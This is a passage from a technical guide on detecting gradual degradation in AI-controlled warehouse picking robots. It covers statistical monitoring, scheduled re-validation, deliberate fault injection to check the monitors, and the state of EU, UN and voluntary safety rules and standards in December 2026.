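*Physical AI* therefore treats the whole configuration as the unit to test and release. The configuration record includes the policy, image processing, command units, controller settings, firmware and hardware revision. It also needs each robot's own camera, tool and force-sensor calibration, because these can differ even between robots of the same model. If every episode carries this record with its date, an operator can find all the robots that share a suspect part or version.

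The records also make it possible to find problems that the fleet average hides. Suppose that 80 robots have gripper type A and 20 have type B, and that every robot does the same number of picks and fails on 2% of them. After an update, type A fails on 1.5% and type B on 3%. The fleet average improves to 1.8% even though type B's failure rate has risen by half.

The operator should then stop the rollout and take the affected robots out of service if the risk warrants it. *Physical AI* recommends restoring the last configuration that passed its tests, checking the calibration and running a physical test before each robot returns to work. Some firmware cannot go back to an earlier version, so the operator needs a tested recovery procedure before installing the update.

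### Test the repair and choose new reference data

After a repair, the operator should repeat the check that revealed the fault and then watch the robot do ordinary work. A few successful picks are weak evidence that the repair worked. *Physical AI* notes that even 20 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. A retrained policy needs physical trials of the failed task, of tasks that worked before and of the normal range of conditions, and none of these trials should come from its training data. A new policy or gripper may also require repeating the full acceptance test.

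If new pads return the picking robot to its original condition, the original reference data still apply and the operator only has to reset the CUSUM to zero. If the failure rate settles at 2.3% instead, someone should find out why the repair fell short before setting a new reference, because every later comparison would then use the higher failure rate as its baseline.

When a lasting change such as new lamps calls for a new reference, all the reference data should be collected after the change. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) warns that a fault detector for ship motors becomes unpredictable if its training data come from both before and after a change. For the picking robot, a reference with five days under the old lamps and five under the new ones would be half out of date, and an ordinary day under the new lamps could trigger an alarm. Collecting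 10,000 picks under the new lamps takes ten days, and the marker checks and failure count can continue in the meantime.

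## Combine monitoring with scheduled re-validation

Once the picking robot is back at work, monitoring and scheduled tests both continue. Testers can choose situations that the robot hasn't met at work and that monitoring therefore can't cover.

Monitoring works best for common situations, and testing works better for rare ones. Counting failures reveals the picking robot's slow decline months before the 200-pick test does. But suppose a person's arm is in the bin only once in every 50,000 picks, or about seven times a year, and the robot should stop when its camera detects the arm. A tester with a foam arm can stage 60 cases in two hours, about as many as occur in eight years of ordinary work. If the robot stops every time, the tester can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 5% of such cases. That result is far too weak to rely on for protecting people, so the robot also needs a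 separate safeguard, such as a light curtain that stops it when someone breaks a beam.

Emergency functions produce almost no data while they are idle. A year without an emergency stop is no evidence that a robot's brakes work, so a tester has to cut the power and measure how far the arm sinks. A Council of the European Union (2025) text on roadworthiness tests describes a similar check for vehicles, in which an inspector activates a safety system and evaluates its sensor values.

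A scheduled test can also reveal that the monitor has failed. If an update cuts off the monitor's data, the lack of alarms can be mistaken for a sign that the robot is working well. If the robot then fails 12 of 200 test picks and the monitor has raised no alarm, someone should check whether the monitor is still receiving data.

| Change or fault | Monitor | Scheduled test |
|---|---|---|
| Slow wear that affects ordinary picks | Usually finds it within weeks | May miss it for months |
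| Dirt on the lens | Can find it between cleanings | Misses it if someone cleans the lens first |
| New products | Can find them as they arrive | Misses them if the test boxes are old |
| Rare, dangerous situations | Has too few examples | Can stage dozens in a day |
| Faulty brakes or emergency stop | Has no data unless the robot tests itself | Can operate them under controlled conditions |
| Monitor that has stopped working | Raises no alarm | Can expose the failure |

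### How long a hidden fault is present

Safety engineers use a simple approximation for faults that stay hidden until a test. Let L be the average number of such faults a year and T the number of years between tests. A fault appears in any one interval with a probability of about LT. It is as likely to appear early in the interval as late, so on average it is present for half of it. The share of time with a hidden fault is therefore about

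LT × 1/2 = LT/2

Suppose a robot's brakes develop a hidden fault once every 20 years on average, so L = 0.05. With a yearly test, a fault is present 2.5% of the time, or about nine days a year. Testing every three months reduces this to 0.62%, or just over two days a year.

The approximation assumes that LT is small, every test finds the fault and repair is immediate. If a test can miss the fault, the longer mean detection delay from the earlier formula replaces T/2. The constant rate L also suits knocks and electronic failures better than failures from wear, which become more likely with age.

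Now suppose the robot also checks its own brakes once a day by pushing each joint briefly against its brake. If such a monitor finds a share c of the faults after an average delay d, the share of time with a hidden fault becomes

L × (c × d + (1 − c) × T/2)

The table assumes that the monitor finds 90% of faults after one day on average.

| Arrangement | Share of time with a hidden fault | Time per year |
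|---|---:|---:|
| Test every year | 2.5% | 9 days |
| Test every three months | 0.62% | 2.3 days |
| Test every year, with the monitor | 0.26% | 23 hours |
| Test every three months, with the monitor | 0.075% | 7 hours |

If ten robots each need their brakes four times a year, testing every three months would leave about one failed stop every four years. Adding the monitor would reduce this to about one every 33 years.

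These figures still assume that the test finds every fault the monitor misses. If it finds only 90% of them, one fault in 100 escapes both. If such faults remain until an overhaul every ten years, they last five years on average and add 0.05 × 0.01 × 5 = 0.25 percentage points, raising the total from 0.075% to about 0.32%. More than three quarters of the time with a hidden fault then comes from 1% of the faults. More frequent testing with the same method would barely help, but a different test might, such as cutting the power while the arm holds its heaviest permitted load.

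### Fixed intervals or intervals set by condition

Fixed intervals are easy to plan and audit, and a busy site manager cannot argue that a test is unnecessary because the robot seems fine. They also protect against faults that produce no warning. If a monitor cannot detect a certain brake fault, a month without alerts is no reason to delay the brake test.

The argument for basing re-validation intervals on condition is that robots wear with use rather than with time. A robot that makes 2,000 picks a day wears out its gripper pads about twice as fast as one that makes 1,000. Needless tests also take up working time, and a technician can disturb a good calibration while checking it. Aviation has a similar debate about helicopters. In EASA's *CRD 2022-03*, a collection of comments on a proposed European rule, a maker of vibration monitoring systems welcomed the agency's effort to create a path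 to condition-based maintenance.

An operator can combine a time limit with a usage limit by testing after 90 days or 90,000 picks, whichever comes first. Monitoring can then bring a test forward but never postpone it beyond the maximum interval.

The hidden-fault formula can be used to set that maximum. If the operator accepts a hidden brake fault for at most 0.5% of the time, then T can be at most 2 × 0.005/0.05 = 0.2 years, or 73 days. Including a monitor that finds 90% of faults in the calculation would lengthen the interval to almost two years. But if the monitor found only half of them, faults would be present 2.4% of the time with that interval, about five times the limit. The operator seldom knows precisely what share of faults the monitor finds, so it is safer to calculate the maximum interval as if there were no monitor.

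### When an alarm should bring a test forward

A test after an alarm should focus on the suspected cause, because repeating the standard test is a poor way to find out whether the alarm was false. The picking robot's failure rate has reached 2.8% when its CUSUM raises the alarm, and at that rate the robot still passes the 200-pick test 89% of the time. A pass therefore does not show that the alarm, which is based on more than 40,000 picks, was false.

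An early test restarts the re-validation interval only for the parts it covers. If a technician tests the gripper in week five, the brake test is still due on its original date.

Some events should also bring a test forward, even when no monitor has raised an alarm. They include software updates, new parts, collisions, a move to another station and long idle periods. The operator already knows about these events, so there is no reason to wait for their effects to appear in the data.

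### Take test cases from recent work

If a test never changes, its results can be compared over the years, but it gradually becomes less like the robot's actual work. One solution is to keep half the boxes the same in every test and take the other half from a random sample of recent orders. If the robot does well on the fixed boxes but badly on the recent ones, new products are a likely cause. If it does badly on both, the robot itself has probably changed.

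Recent failures, near misses and human interventions are good sources of difficult test cases. The operator should report results on these cases separately, because a set of past failures exaggerates how often the robot fails in normal operation. Engineers should also keep test cases out of retraining. Otherwise a good score may only mean that the policy has learned those cases.

Testers can also use monitoring data to adjust test results for a changed mix of work. Suppose the robot fails on 11 of 100 glossy test boxes and 1 of 100 matt ones, a combined rate of 6%. If monitoring shows that 30% of current orders are glossy, weighting the two rates by that mix gives an estimated failure rate of 4%, as in the earlier example. If glossy boxes later grow to half of all orders, the estimate rises to 6% without another test. These estimates hold as long as the failure rate for each kind of box stays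 the same as in the test. Weighting also lets testers include extra boxes of a rare kind, to measure its failure rate more precisely, without distorting the overall estimate.

### Introduce faults to check the monitor

If updates silently disconnect a monitor once every two years on average, and someone checks it once a year, it is out of action about 21% of the time. (The approximation LT/2 would give 25%, but it is inaccurate when LT is this large.) If this happened to the brake monitor, brake faults would be present about 0.19% of the time instead of 0.075%, even with tests every three months. Checking the monitor monthly would cut its downtime to about 2%.

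The simplest check is a daily message that confirms how many picks the monitor processed. A missing message, or a count of 0 on a working day, should raise an alarm. The message shows that data are arriving, but not that the monitor would notice a fault. Failing to notice faults is the weakness NHTSA alleges in Tesla's visibility warnings.

To check that a monitor will raise an alarm, the operator has to introduce a fault on purpose. For the failure count, an engineer can copy recent records and relabel about 1.8% of the successes as failures, which raises the failure rate from 2% to 3.8%. The CUSUM should raise an alarm after about 2.5 days of records, which software can process in seconds.

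A copied data stream does not test the camera or the gripper, so the operator also needs to introduce physical faults. A 0.7 mm shim under one edge of the camera bracket tilts the camera by about 1 degree. Refitting the worn pads from the last replacement creates a realistic gripper fault. The robot should be away from people during these trials, and a second person should confirm afterwards that everything is back in place. Some trials should be unannounced to the staff who handle alarms, to check that the alarms reach them and not, for example, a former employee's inbox.

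Detecting a few introduced faults is weak evidence that a monitor is reliable. If it detects all of ten, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. It would have to detect 29 in a row to support the 90% figure in the brake example. Even then, real faults may be slower and less obvious than the ones an engineer thinks to introduce.

### A yearly plan for ten picking robots

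Suppose a warehouse has ten picking robots, each making 1,000 picks a day. The staff are a shift leader, a technician, a robot engineer and a safety manager. The intervals and limits below are examples and would need adjusting to the site's risks.

| When | Task | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Every pick | Record the outcome and update that robot's CUSUM | Robot engineer |
| Every morning, before cleaning | Check the marker, the empty gripper's force reading, the brakes and the monitor's daily message | Shift leader |
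| Every week | Inspect 50 randomly chosen picks by hand | Shift leader |
| Every month | Introduce faults into copied data and review the size of automatic corrections | Robot engineer |
| Every two months | Test the emergency stop, light curtain and brakes | Technician, with the safety manager's signature |
| Every 90 days for each robot | Run 200 ordinary picks and 20 staged rare situations | Technician |
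| Every year | Introduce physical faults and review the alarm limits, test cases and reference data | Robot engineer and safety manager |

For ten robots, a CUSUM limit of 15.1 keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year to at most 1%, using the earlier bound, which assumes independent picks. The slow decline still triggers an alarm near day 42.

Other tests depend on events:

| Event | Response | Deadline |
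|---|---|---|
| CUSUM alarm on one robot | Find the cause, repair it and run the 200-pick test | Start within a day |
| Marker moves by more than 3 pixels | Check the mount and calibration, then make 20 trial picks | Same day |
| New product exceeds 5% of orders | Test 50 picks of that product | Within a week |
| Software update | Run the full test on two robots | Before the other eight receive it |
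| Emergency function fails a test | Stop that robot and test the function on the other nine | Immediately |
| Monitor misses an introduced fault | Repair the monitor and rerun it on stored data since its last successful check | Within two days |

The technician should spread the 90-day tests out, testing one robot every nine days. Suppose that a shared cause, such as new lamps, raises every robot's failure rate to 3.8%. The first failed test then comes after about 21 days on average, compared with about 46 days if the technician tested all ten robots on the same day every 90 days. Spreading out the tests doesn't help with a fault in a single robot.

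At two minutes per pick, the 40 quarterly tests take about 290 hours a year. The emergency tests take another 15 hours if each lasts 15 minutes. An operator who cannot spare this much time could test fewer ordinary picks, because the CUSUM already measures how often they fail, but should keep the staged situations and emergency tests.

The shift leader has to ship boxes on time, so someone else should decide whether to postpone a test. In this plan the safety manager can move a test within its maximum interval, but nobody can move it beyond that. A robot with an overdue emergency test stops until the test is done.

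### What the law required in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is the law that most clearly covers slow decline. Its current text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* page, requires providers of high-risk AI systems (usually the companies that develop them) to collect and analyse data on performance "throughout their lifetime". The data must show whether a system still meets the Act's requirements, which include accuracy and robustness, so monitoring has to cover a gradual loss of accuracy even if nobody gets hurt. Article 73 separately covers the reporting of serious incidents.

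Article 72 does not prescribe statistical tests, alarm limits or test intervals. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for the monitoring plan.

In practice the duty had not yet begun for robots. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as those in critical infrastructure and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 72 was not postponed, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk were postponed.

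There is also an exemption for older designs. A company that sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can generally keep selling the same model without the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Wear is not a design change, so robots of an older model could age for years without the monitoring duty applying to them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

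The Omnibus moved machinery, including factory arms and most other industrial robots, to the part of the Act that leaves most high-risk duties to sector-specific law. That part already covered road vehicles and civil aviation, including drones. The Commission must now add equivalents of the monitoring and incident duties to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

Most of the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025). Machinery sold in the EU before then must comply with the 2006 Machinery Directive. Both laws deal mainly with the safety of a machine's design and the instructions that come with it, although these can cover wear and maintenance.

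EU employers already have a binding duty to check work equipment for deterioration. Directive 2009/104/EC requires periodic inspections, and tests where appropriate, for equipment whose deterioration could cause danger. It also requires special inspections after events such as accidents, modifications or long idle periods. For a robot with worn brakes, this directive matters more today than the AI Act. But it covers only dangerous deterioration at work, so it would not necessarily apply to a control policy that drops a few more boxes each month.

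### Rules for automated vehicles

The EU's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to show that the automated driving system (ADS) is free of unreasonable risk "during the ADS lifetime". They must also report data from vehicles in use to the approval authorities.

A UN forum adopted a broader set of rules, the draft Regulation No. 185 on automated driving, in June 2026. According to the United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, the regulation becomes binding on the participating countries unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It was therefore not in force in December 2026 and could take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. Countries that object or choose not to apply it are not bound.

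The new rules place more weight on monitoring than older vehicle rules do. A meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) explains that they rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, in-service monitoring and reporting, and a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must monitor and report performance continuously after deployment.

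Much of the reporting, however, starts from events. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes reports on critical and significant occurrences. TRL's *Safety Monitoring Framework*, a proposal for Britain from a transport research company, likewise uses unsafe events as its main source of data. A slow loss of braking performance might not appear in such reports until it had contributed to enough events.

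The European Commission has proposed adding leading indicators to the UN rules, which would help. The proposal appears in working papers from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. Leading indicators measure warning signs such as near misses, while lagging indicators count crashes and injuries. In the Commission's analysis of driving data that included 1,402 crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883. This suggests that the distance is a useful measure of danger, but the analysis did not test whether it reveals an ageing sensor.

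Regular vehicle inspections do not yet fill this gap. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists sensor wear and software updates among the changes that affect a vehicle over its life. It describes safety assessment of automated vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational" and notes that periodic inspections were not designed for such systems.

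In the United States, NHTSA was revising its voluntary guidance, with possible chapters on maintenance and continuous safety monitoring. The agency planned to accept comments until 31 July 2027.

### Voluntary standards

A company must follow a standard only if a law, an approval authority or a contract requires it. Three standards address safety after deployment, but two of them apply only to road vehicles.

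ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, such as when a working camera cannot cope with glare. It calls for a process to monitor vehicles in the field and deal with newly discovered risks. The standard suits changes in traffic and surroundings better than failed parts, which ISO 26262 covers.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI in road vehicles and is the closest of the three to drift monitoring. It treats a difference between a model's development data and the data it receives in service as a safety concern, and it includes measures for monitoring AI after deployment. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document ISO can publish before a full international standard is ready.

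UL 4600 covers autonomous products more broadly and uses a safety case. Under it, developers should consider the whole life of the product, including maintenance and ageing, and use safety performance indicators to check whether the claims in the safety case remain true. A developer of the picking robot might claim that its camera stays within half a degree of its original position, and use the daily marker check as the indicator. UL 4600 leaves the numerical limits to the developer.

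AVSC (2023), an industry consortium for automated vehicle safety, recommends using fleet data to check the risk assumptions developers made before deployment.

| Rule or standard | Status in December 2026 | Slow degradation or incidents? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Binding law, but high-risk rules postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Slow degradation |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Binding law, with the same practical delay | Serious incidents |
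| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding, mostly from 20 January 2027, with AI additions due by August 2028 | Mainly design now, with both to follow |
| EU work equipment directive | Binding on employers through national law | Dangerous deterioration, and inspection after incidents |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | Binding | Safety over the system's lifetime, and reports from use |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Not yet in force | Continuous monitoring, with much of the reporting based on events |
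| ISO 21448 | Voluntary | New risks found in the field, less suited to worn parts |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Slow degradation of AI through changed data, as well as incidents |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Both, including ageing and maintenance |
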